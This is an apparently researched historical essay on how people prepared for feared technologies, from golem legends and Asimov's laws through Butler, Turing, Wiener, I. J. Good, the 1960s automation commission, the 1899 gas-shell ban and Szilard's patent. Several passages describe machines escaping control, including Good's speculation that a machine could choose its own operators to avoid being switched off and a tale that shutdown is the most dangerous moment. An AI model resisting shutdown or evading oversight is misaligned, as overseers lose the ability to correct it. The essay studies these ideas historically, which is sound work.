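The alchemists went beyond stories in a different way, by writing instructions. The Arabic works attributed to Jabir ibn Hayyan, from around the ninth century, describe how to artificially generate minerals, plants, animals and even people. In one method, the operator puts ingredients in a vessel shaped like the desired creature and heats it inside a rotating sphere that imitates the heavens.

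The best-known recipe for a homunculus, or little man, is in *De natura rerum*, a sixteenth-century book attributed to the physician Paracelsus, who may not have written it. The alchemist seals human semen in a glass vessel and keeps it warm for forty days, until it moves. He then feeds it a preparation of human blood for forty weeks, and it becomes a tiny child. The book advises raising the child with care but suggests no precautions against it. It also advises keeping the secret until the end of the world, more out of reverence than fear, but printers published it.

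In 1404 the English Parliament banned a different technology that alchemists did not have, making it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver. The law is usually attributed to worry about the coinage and about who might grow rich. It lasted until 1689, when the chemist Robert Boyle, who thought it hindered research, helped to get it repealed. No comparable statute against homunculi is known, which suggests that rulers took the threat to their money more seriously.

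Stories of talking heads led to even less preparation. The twelfth-century chronicler William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II, owned a head that answered questions with yes or no. Later storytellers said that the friar Roger Bacon had one too, and that Thomas Aquinas had smashed a speaking automaton made by his teacher, Albertus Magnus. Aquinas's destruction of the automaton is the only countermeasure in these stories, and it is itself a legend. The stories hurt the scholars' reputations by making their learning look like sorcery. In 1625 the French librarian Gabriel Naudé wrote a book to clear great men of the charge of magic.

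### When did the golem run out of control?

The best-known golem legend credits Judah Loew, a rabbi in Prague who died in 1609, with making one. According to NEH's *Golem Revival*, neither he nor his disciples mentioned it. The legend was apparently still unfamiliar in the late eighteenth century. On the Main Line's *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (2010) cites a 1784 satire by Saul Berlin that mocks both a golem and one of Loew's supposed miracles, but attributes the golem to a different rabbi.

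Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the Prague story to Seligmann Kohn's 1834 novel *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, where the golem already gets out of control. Loew puts a fresh talisman in its mouth each evening, but one Friday he forgets and goes to the synagogue. The golem takes this as its release and begins to shake the building. Loew stops the congregation in the middle of the psalm that brings in the Sabbath, runs home and changes the talisman, and the golem calms down.

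Kohn's golem runs wild because its master missed routine maintenance, and Elijah's was dangerous because it grew. In writing about AI, by contrast, the golem usually does harm by obeying an order too exactly. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", an immensely powerful being that carries out instructions to the letter. Their example of a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper comes from Terry Pratchett, who published *Feet of Clay*, his comic novel about golems, in 1996. Aish's *AI and the Golem* likewise compares a literal-minded golem to the imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclips because someone told it to make them.

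A golem that takes orders too literally appears in Jewish tales, but probably not in old ones. In Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection* (2008), Loew's wife tells the golem to pour water into a barrel but doesn't tell it to stop when the barrel is full, and it floods the kitchen. Levine's *Qualities of the Golem* places a tale of the wife misusing the golem among those about "Yosele". That name suggests a late date, because Redfield (2011), in *Cooking the Books*, finds it first in a book that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909. Rosenberg claimed to have found an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, but Jewish Action's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* shows that the account was a hoax. According to Going Medieval's *On AI and the golem*, a version in which the golem buries the ghetto in porridge comes from a modern children's book.

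The plot is ancient, but it comes from a different story. In Goethe's 1797 poem, the sorcerer's apprentice cannot stop his enchanted broom from fetching water, and the Greek satirist Lucian told much the same story in the second century. Writers on AI have mostly attributed this failure to the golem.

### Frankenstein and the robots

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the scientist himself takes a precaution. Victor Frankenstein agrees to make a mate for his creature, but tears her apart half-finished because he fears the pair might have children and fill the world with "a race of devils". The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and later Victor's bride. Shelley leaves open whether Victor saved humanity or only provoked the two murders.

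Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh, and they kill every human but one. Here too, people try to prevent the danger. Helena, a visitor who pities the robots, persuades a scientist to make them more human, and these altered robots lead the revolt. She later burns the only instructions for making robots, which were the one thing the surviving humans could have bargained with. The factory's director plans to build robots of different nations, who would hate one another too much to unite, but he runs out of time.

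Neither *Frankenstein* (1818) nor *R.U.R.* (1921) led any government to regulate artificial people, who were no closer to being created in 1921 than in 1818. People later used the stories as a quick way to describe other dangers. For example, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, invoked Frankenstein when the city debated recombinant DNA research in 1976.

### What were Asimov's laws for?

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers. He reasoned that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as knives have handles. His story "Runaround" (1942) set out three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

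The laws also gave him plots, because they could go wrong in instructive ways. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the second law pulls on Speedy only weakly, while the manufacturer has strengthened the third law because he was expensive. There is danger near the pool, and the third law pushes Speedy away more strongly as he approaches. The order draws him back as he retreats, so he circles at the distance where the two balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which brings in the first law and overrides the other two.

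Engineers have not installed the three laws in working robots, and it's hard to see how they could. A machine that obeyed the first law would have to recognise every person, foresee the effects of everything it did or failed to do, and know what counts as harm. Factories have instead relied on fences, emergency stops and limits on speed and force.

The laws did influence engineers in other ways. Joseph Engelberger, who co-founded the first industrial robot company, said Asimov's stories had inspired him. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, which tried to turn part of the first law into working software. They imagined telling a program to free up disk space and finding that it had deleted irreplaceable files. They proposed letting users mark conditions that the program must never disturb, and others that it may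 disturb but must restore before it finishes.

Others rejected Asimov's laws and wrote their own rules in contrast to them. A group of British researchers met in 2010 to write principles for real robots, and decided that the rules should bind the people who design and use the machines, because people are the responsible agents. *Beyond Asimov* (2009), by Robin Murphy and David Woods, similarly places the duty on people. Its first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards.

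### Was any of it useful?

By the tests used for the Year 2000 repair, the golem rulings were very cheap, because they diverted no money. They also held up no research. Nobody could make a golem, so the rabbis got no feedback on whether their rules would work.

Ashkenazi's biographer Yosie Levine, quoted in Jewish Journal, says that the responsum, a ruling about prayer, often served as the starting point for discussions of robots, clones and human embryos. That starting point may not take people very far, though. A writer in Jewish Vues complains that much Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the legal status of a golem.

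The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved, by 18 votes to none, a paper by Daniel Nevins on the principles that should govern the conduct of actual machines, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019). Nevins says in his summary that he drew on the law of agency, damages and limited liability, and concluded that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. Rabbis had developed most of that law for disputes between people, so it was useful whether or not anyone ever built a thinking machine. This general preparation seems to have been more useful here than a ruling on who counts towards the quorum of ten for prayer.

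The stories also contained some ideas that later writers needed. Ashkenazi and Emden separated what a made being is owed from whether it is dangerous, and people who argue about AI still confuse the two. Emden's tale of the scarred rabbi suggests that the most dangerous moment with a powerful creature may be when it is switched off. Asimov showed that sensible rules can combine to produce behaviour that none of their authors wanted. Engineers might well have thought of all this anyway once they had machines to worry about, so the stories probably saved them some time at most.

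### Scholem's golem

In June 1965 the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, invited Gershom Scholem, the leading scholar of Jewish mysticism, to speak at the unveiling of a new computer. Scholem had already nicknamed it the Golem of Rehovot, and Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* reports that he named it Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1.

Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* summarises the address. Scholem treated making a golem as affirming human creative power, and praised the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener for the magic behind the modern golem. He warned that a golem may "outgrow that control and develop destructive potentialities". He ended by telling the machine and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

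Scholem's alarm was good-humoured and speculative, since the computer in the room could not have destroyed anything. He proposed no rule and asked for no research. His choice of legend also shows how quickly a story can acquire authority. He opened with the great rabbi of Prague, whose golem story had first appeared in print only about 130 years earlier.

### Do such stories prepare people or mislead them?

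Vudka argues that old legends help prepare people for new machines, because stories about AI influence how engineers build it, how the public receives it and how governments regulate it. Weld and Etzioni, for example, found a research problem in a line of fiction. Stories can also get people to think about a danger before there is any evidence to study, which is when Collingridge thought control was easiest.

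The case against relying on stories is that they influence which danger people think about. University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* reports the view of Gantt Gurley, one of the scholars who traced the Prague legend, that the early versions were about a rabbi who overreached by using God's name. The golem became a protector of the Jews only in the early twentieth century, when people felt they needed one. Someone who looks to the legend for advice may therefore get whichever moral its most recent tellers preferred.

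According to Redfield, the bioethicist Paul Wolpe cited Loew's golem to a US presidential commission on synthetic biology in 2010 as evidence that Jewish tradition looked kindly on making life. Wolpe said that Loew had regarded the golem as part of humanity's share in creation, and compared the erasable letter on its forehead to a "safety valve" that scientists had built into their organisms. Redfield objects that the real Loew disapproved of magic and never mentioned a golem, and that the biologists' safety device was still only a proposal.

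The misleading talk is not evidence that the commission decided anything differently, and Redfield does not say that the talk changed a decision. But the choice of source mattered, because in the version Wolpe used, the rabbi removes a letter and the creature dies, while in the older account, which Emden got from his father, the creature fights back.

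## What did early fears of machines lead to?

Golems were legendary, but by 1800 British employers were installing real machines that did skilled work. Over the next two centuries, most people who feared machines were worried about their wages. A few worried that machines would take control, but that fear led to much less action than the fear about wages.

### The Luddites

The Luddites fought machines that were already in use, though their name now stands for fear of the future. The attacks began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread in 1812 to wool finishers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire. Bands of men broke into workshops, smashed machines with hammers, and sent threatening letters in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The knitters accepted the knitting frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old, but objected to employers who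 used it to make shoddy stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay.

Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers into the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Attacks recurred until 1816, then died out.

The Luddites acted at a time when the law banned trade unions, and Eric Hobsbawm called their tactics "collective bargaining by riot". Few historians now describe them as enemies of technology. Handloom weavers' earnings did fall, by more than half over the following decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. *The Economics of Technological Change* (Krugman, 2026) traces economists' own worries about machines to the same period. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, conceded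 in 1821 that machinery could harm workers.

The Luddites made no forecast that later events could confirm or refute.

### Samuel Butler's war on machines

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, forecast that people would in time become a race inferior to machines. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived and begun writing about it for *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch. He made the forecast in a letter to the paper that June, signed "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life. Butler argued that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He therefore called for the immediate destruction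 of every machine, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of such ideas. If that was impossible, Butler added, the harm was already done and people were already slaves. He made this point as a joke, but it describes the same entrenchment that Collingridge wrote about more than a century later.

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that had taken this advice. A scholar says he doesn't fear any existing machine, but fears how fast machines are turning into something else. He argues that animals took millions of years to develop, while machines have come almost as far in a few centuries, and he wants to destroy them while people still can. After years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen, the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Civil war then nearly ruins the country.

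Butler was at least partly joking. In 1865 he took nearly the opposite view in a letter to *The Press*, describing machines as extensions of the human body that helped the species improve. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as a satire on Darwin's theory, although Butler denied in a later preface that he had meant to laugh at Darwin. He seems to have been serious about the question of why, if living things are only very intricate mechanisms, a sufficiently intricate machine would not be alive.

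Nobody acted on Butler's warning. New Zealand's first public steam railway opened in Christchurch less than six months after his letter appeared. In 1935, a writer in *The Press* valued the letter as the source of ideas that he developed in *Erewhon* (the article is reproduced on Papers Past as *Darwin Among the Machines*).

### Did the early industrial age fear the end of civilisation?

Butler is a test case for the claim in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation did not exist during the Industrial Revolution, or even during the rapid changes that began in the 1860s. According to the article, the nearest thing was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that industry would run out of fuel. Popular fear arrived abruptly after the First World War, when people concluded that ever more powerful weapons would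 eventually destroy civilisation.

The claim holds for mass belief, although some people did have such fears. Butler's pseudonymous letter in a colonial newspaper is not evidence of a popular fear. Neither is the 1862 letter in which the American historian Henry Adams told his brother that humanity might one day commit suicide by blowing up the world. H. G. Wells is a harder case, because he was one of the most widely read authors of the time. In his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), fleets of airships bomb civilisation into collapse. Some of the public had therefore met the idea before 1914, though people who bought the novel did not necessarily believe it.

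The article also suggests that people want more technological apocalypses than actually occur. The dates fit a simpler explanation equally well. People began to fear that weapons could destroy civilisation at about the time weapons were becoming capable of it. The article accepts that they were right to expect more destructive weapons. Their fear also helped to create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the building of warships.

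### Alan Turing's two broadcasts

Butler's idea reached computer science through Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon*. Gonçalves quotes two BBC talks from 1951 in which Turing took up its theme. In one, he said that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could control it by cutting the power at strategic moments. He added that if this danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In the other, he argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage.

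Turing proposed no precautions. He discouraged only one kind of work, making machines look human, which he thought futile and likely to be unpleasant.

Turing's critics had begun to answer him two years earlier, when he told *The Times* that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that a machine could not write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. Trethowan was one of the few to consider the danger, remarking that people might have to guard against hostile machines as the Erewhonians had. Most of the argument was about whether machines could think, and people who were sure they could not had no reason to ask how to control them.

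Scholars still disagree about how serious Turing was in his predictions about machines. The philosopher Jack Copeland dismissed the predictions as "comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves thinks Turing believed such machines were possible and used irony to mock intellectuals who were afraid of losing their standing.

### Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's answer

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Unlike Turing, he wanted people to change what they were doing. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described a danger that could arise even if machines did not rebel.

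Wiener first argued that machines work so fast that one may finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. His example was a draughts program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it. Someone who cannot follow what a machine is doing will not know when to switch it off, even with a switch in reach. Wiener compared this to a patient who falls over because his muscles, though sound, send him no signals about the position of his body.

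Wiener also feared that machines would obey their instructions too literally. If a bottle factory were programmed for maximum output, its owner might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

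In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener went on to propose general ways to prepare for the dangers of machines. He thought failsafe devices were useful against a danger engineers already understood, but of very little value against one nobody had recognised. He wanted human experts to stay involved at every stage. For instance, a translation machine could offer several versions of a sentence and leave the choice to a linguist, and a diagnostic machine should not complete a diagnosis without a doctor. He also called for independent study of systems that combine people and machines.

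Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the draughts program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper headline from that year reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat. In his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

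Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will, but Wiener's argument didn't depend on their having one. The factory owner in Wiener's example is ruined by a machine that does exactly what someone put in. Wiener had also answered the argument that nothing comes out of a machine that wasn't put in, in the article Samuel was responding to. People can write a rule without foreseeing what it will lead to, and the "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel said a machine could derive from its programmer's rules include the cases that worried Wiener. Their real disagreement was over whether programmers could foresee the results in time, and Samuel's position was harder to defend because his own program had beaten him at checkers.

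After Wiener's death, Samuel returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), calling Wiener's later concern "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". That was a fair description of the first twenty years. But in the same comments Samuel listed ways in which computers had already gone beyond what Wiener had thought possible in 1952, and in a draft he admitted that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's worries. Few machines in 1981 were both powerful and too fast to supervise, so the first twenty years were weak evidence about what such machines would do.

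### I. J. Good and the last invention

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, considered what would happen if machines could design machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected the hardest step to be a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate it and ask it to design its successor. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978. An editor's note added to the essay warned that even a very intelligent machine might make slow progress on some problems, such as those of psychical research, but did not mention control.

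Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes him as thinking it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

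The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so it was not mainly a warning. In an extract published on Gizmodo, James Barrat points out that later writers usually leave out both this sentence and the condition about docility. He also reports that in 1998 Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

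By 1970 Good was calling for preparation. Muehlhauser quotes him doubting that people could simply cut the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and proposed an association to discuss them. Little seems to have come of this, and organised work on AI safety began only around 2000.

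### The American automation scare

Wiener's warnings about jobs reached more powerful people. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, about the automatic factories that were coming. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he said he had found union officials "totally unprepared" for questions about the very existence of labour. By the early 1960s there was what McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls an "automation panic" among the press and public. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes a plan from that time for retraining workers whose skills machines had made obsolete.

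The boldest forecast came in "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum that a group of activists, economists and scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. It argued that computers joined to automatic machines could produce almost without limit and would need fewer and fewer workers. It concluded that jobs could then no longer be the main way of distributing income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. The memorandum gave much less space to the other two revolutions, in weapons and civil rights.

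Johnson did not adopt the plan, but in August 1964 he signed a law creating a commission to study the automation expected over the next decade. Its 14 members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and, from 1965, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming when Congress set up the commission.

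The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. The report blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade mainly on demand that had grown too slowly to keep up with productivity and a growing labour force. It argued that technology destroyed particular jobs but not the need for work. The chairman's introduction credited tax cuts and other fiscal policies from early 1964 with bringing unemployment down from 5.4% to about 4%. The commissioners nevertheless made eight main proposals, most of which had little success.

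| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Public jobs for people who could find no other work | Congress paid for temporary public jobs from 1971 and ended them in the early 1980s |
| A minimum income for families | A plan by President Nixon passed the House but failed in the Senate; in 1972 Congress set a federal minimum for the old, blind and disabled only |
| Extra education for disadvantaged people | Congress had begun funding this for children in 1965, and continued |
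| A national computer system to match people with jobs | Local systems began in the late 1960s; a national one came in the 1990s |
| Federal control of state employment offices | The states kept control |
| Permanent help for families leaving declining areas | No general programme; some workers displaced by imports could get help |
| A system of social accounts, to compare the costs and benefits of policies | A federal department published a trial report in 1969 |
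| Continuous study of national goals | Nixon appointed a small staff in 1969 and disbanded it a year later |

These later measures also had other causes, such as poverty and recession, so the commission deserves only part of the credit even where Congress acted.

Employment grew anyway, from about 69 million Americans in 1964 to 78 million in 1969, when unemployment was about 3.5%. Few of the proposals were in force by then, so they cannot explain the improvement, but the tax cut probably can. A critic in Commentary's *Automation and the State* had objected that output was growing by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for those who most needed them. If machines had broken the link between output and employment, more spending should not have brought the jobs back, so the tax cut makes this a better test than most historical cases provide. Unemployment rose again in the 1970s, but according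 to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, the public mostly blamed that decade's economic troubles on Japanese imports. The forecast that work would end was wrong for the decade the commission studied.

The commission also described harm that had already happened. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and a low national unemployment rate did little to help miners in towns without a working mine. The chairman called Appalachia, a mining region, evidence of the country's failure to cope. Farm machinery had also pushed many Black workers into the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have taken.

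### What waiting cost and what it saved

Governments acted on fears about jobs and weapons because voters, employers or soldiers had already suffered losses. They did nothing about the possibility of machines taking control, which had not yet hurt anyone.

Waiting to see whether automation would end work was right for the economy as a whole, but it hurt particular places. If Johnson had reorganised the country around a guaranteed income in 1964, he would have been preparing for a society without work, which never came. Permanent help for families in declining areas would have been useful either way, because mines and mills were already closing.

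Waiting to prepare for machines escaping control probably avoided much wasted effort. A government that trusted Good's first predicted date would have designed its safeguards for 1978 around computers that played draughts. Good correctly guessed that artificial neural networks would be important, but nobody in 1965 could have tested a method for controlling the kind of system he imagined.

Wiener's independent study and Good's association differ in that they would have cost very little and did not depend on guessing which machine would be built or when. They might have given later researchers trained colleagues and a clearer account of the problem. They might equally have produced thirty years of papers about the wrong machines, or encouraged somebody to build the feared machine sooner.

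## Did early action against gas shells and atomic bombs work?

Nobody acted on Wiener's or Good's proposals about machines, but governments had acted much earlier against a weapon that no army yet had. They agreed at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899 not to fire shells that spread poisonous gas. In 1915, German troops gassed thousands of soldiers by releasing the gas from cylinders instead of shells.

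Preparation for the atomic bomb was of a different kind, and Leo Szilard did most of it. He tried a secret patent, a pact of silence among physicists and a letter to the American president, with very different results.

### A promise about a weapon nobody had

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only to wars between parties to the declaration, and it lapsed if a country that was not a party joined either side.

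The ban on gas shells passed easily. The only vote against it in committee came from the United States, according to *The Peace Conference at The Hague* (Holls, 1900), an account by a member of the American delegation. Britain voted for it on condition that everyone else did, and joined only in August 1907, according to treaty papers published by the FCDO (1907), the British foreign ministry.

The same delegates were much less willing to give up weapons that were nearly ready. Inventors had already shown working automatic rifles, though no country had adopted them. Nine states voted to ban them, six voted against and six abstained, and Russia was the only great power in favour. Russia also wanted to ban all new weapons based on electricity or chemistry, but the conference put that off. The votes fit Collingridge's view that control is easiest early on. Banning gas shells required almost no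 sacrifice, because no army had any.

The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that it was too early to vote. No gas shell was in practical use or had been adequately tested, so nobody knew whether it would win battles or cause needless suffering. Mahan noted that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and every navy now used them. He also thought it illogical to object to gassing men when a navy could sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred. He wanted governments to wait for a working shell so that they could vote intelligently.

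Mahan was right that the delegates knew little, but he did not explain why governments that refused to give up automatic rifles would give up gas shells once they had them.

The war settled only part of Mahan's argument. According to a 1927 U.S. Naval Institute article, gas caused about 30% of American casualties, but only 2% of those men died, compared with 24% of the other casualties. This suggests that gas was less deadly than shells and bullets, as Mahan had thought possible. However, the Americans arrived late, when armies already had masks, and the article was urging the navy to prepare for chemical war. After the war, advocates of gas based their case on Mahan's reasoning, according to The Trench, a website on chemical weapons.

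### How Germany got round the wording

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany had signed the declaration, but the gas came from cylinders rather than projectiles. When a member of Parliament asked about this in May, the minister Harold Tennant conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said that its purpose had obviously been to stop the gas, however it travelled (Hansard, 1915).

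The word "sole" had already left another gap. In October 1914 the Germans had fired shrapnel shells packed with an irritant powder, and in January 1915 they fired shells that combined tear gas with explosive. Germany could argue that spreading gas was not the sole object of these shells, because they also contained metal or explosive.

Another American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had warned the conference about this kind of mistake in the debate on expanding bullets. He said it was dangerous to "cover a principle by the specification of details". If the rule described one kind of bullet, a designer could make a crueller one that did not fit the description, such as one that tumbled end over end inside the body. Crozier wanted to forbid any bullet that did more than put a man out of action. The committee voted 20 to 2 to keep the detailed wording.

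Better wording would probably not have saved the gas ban, though. Shells were scarce in early 1915 and held too little gas to make a dense cloud, so the Germans had practical reasons to choose cylinders. The same conference's rules of land warfare also banned poison in general terms, as Crozier preferred, and they did not stop the attack either. Later in the war, both sides fired the kind of gas shells they had renounced. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and the Allies fired their own mustard shells eleven months later. By then the declaration had arguably lapsed, because the United States, which had never joined it, had entered the war in April 1917.

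The American secretary of state, John Hay, had predicted the outcome better. In his instructions to the delegates, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article, he doubted that countries at war would resist the temptation to break such an agreement. The declaration provided for no inspections or penalties, so a government that expected gas to win the war had little reason to comply.

The ban was still reasonable given what the delegates knew at the time. It had few downsides, and they had identified a real danger sixteen years ahead. But it failed to prevent gas warfare, and they might have done more good by also preparing for the ban to fail. The troops at Ypres had no masks, yet after an appeal by Lord Kitchener, the war minister, British women made 100,000 chemical-soaked pads within a day. By the time Germany released phosgene, a deadlier gas, that December, British intelligence had learned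 of the plan and the soldiers had protection.

### Did the ban shape later law?

The 1899 declaration remained in force after it failed. *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists 60 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows Montenegro taking on its obligations in 2007.

In 1925 governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poisonous gases in war, however they are delivered. They had learned from the First World War, when armies got around the 1899 promise not to use gas shells by releasing gas from cylinders. The 1899 promise still served as a precedent, because the protocol's preamble cites earlier treaties that had condemned gas. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned making and keeping chemical weapons, and set up inspections to check compliance.

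It is harder to judge how much of this the declaration caused. Soldiers and civilians had seen what gas did, which is enough to explain the 1925 protocol. The objection to poison was also older than the declaration. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*, an online history, traces it to an 1874 declaration that no state ratified, and finds that the Hague conferences had little effect on warfare in the following 25 years. According to a chapter from NDU Press, the publisher of the US military's National Defense University, most people already called chemical weapons immoral on the eve of the First World War. The delegates of 1899 seem to have written down an existing taboo, and so made it easier for their successors to codify it properly.

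### Szilard's idea and his patent

In September 1933 Szilard was living in London, having fled Germany when Hitler took power. As he crossed Southampton Row, thinking about a newspaper report in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power, he saw how it might work. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two neutrons, those two could hit two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would involve about a million billion billion atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had the idea five years before anyone discovered fission and 12 years before the bomb fell on Hiroshima (Bernstein 1987, *Leo Szilard*).

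Szilard's idea was less complete than popular accounts suggest. Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard*, a profile for Physics World, that Szilard imagined a nucleus splitting into smaller parts. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard had no such process in mind. He expected something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom unstable and the atom then gives off another neutron or two. In 1934 he applied for a patent on what would follow if such a reaction existed, but no experiment supported any of his candidates.

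Szilard asked the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. AI Impacts says the War Office agreed, but Hargittai says Szilard assigned the patent to the Admiralty.

Historians disagree about what Szilard hoped to gain from the patent. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes it as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted to force military experts to read it and hoped they would pay for experiments. Grace's study of Szilard, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, does not settle what his purpose was, but concludes that the patent achieved neither secrecy nor attention.

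The officials who ignored Szilard's idea acted sensibly given what people knew in 1934. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason to have thought at the time that the idea would work. Patenting it was still reasonable because a patent was so cheap. In hindsight, the patent's main benefit was that it kept Szilard interested in the subject.

The world may also have been lucky that nobody funded Szilard. He planned to fire neutrons at one element after another until he found a chain reaction. According to Hargittai, Szilard was later glad that he had not done this in Britain, because the results might have given Germany the bomb first. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard would have got far. Szilard was not a great experimenter and wanted to start with elements well away from uranium. Enrico Fermi, a much better experimenter, had already bombarded uranium in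 1934 and failed to notice that he was splitting it.

### What five years of thinking gave him

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the missing reaction in December 1938, when they split uranium with neutrons. Szilard, who had moved to New York, heard about it in January. He knew at once to measure how many new neutrons each split atom released, because a chain reaction would need more than one. Wellerstein says that five years of work on the problem had prepared Szilard better than anyone else to see this, and to tell which of his old ideas were good.

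But Szilard's lead in physics was short. Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing of fission.

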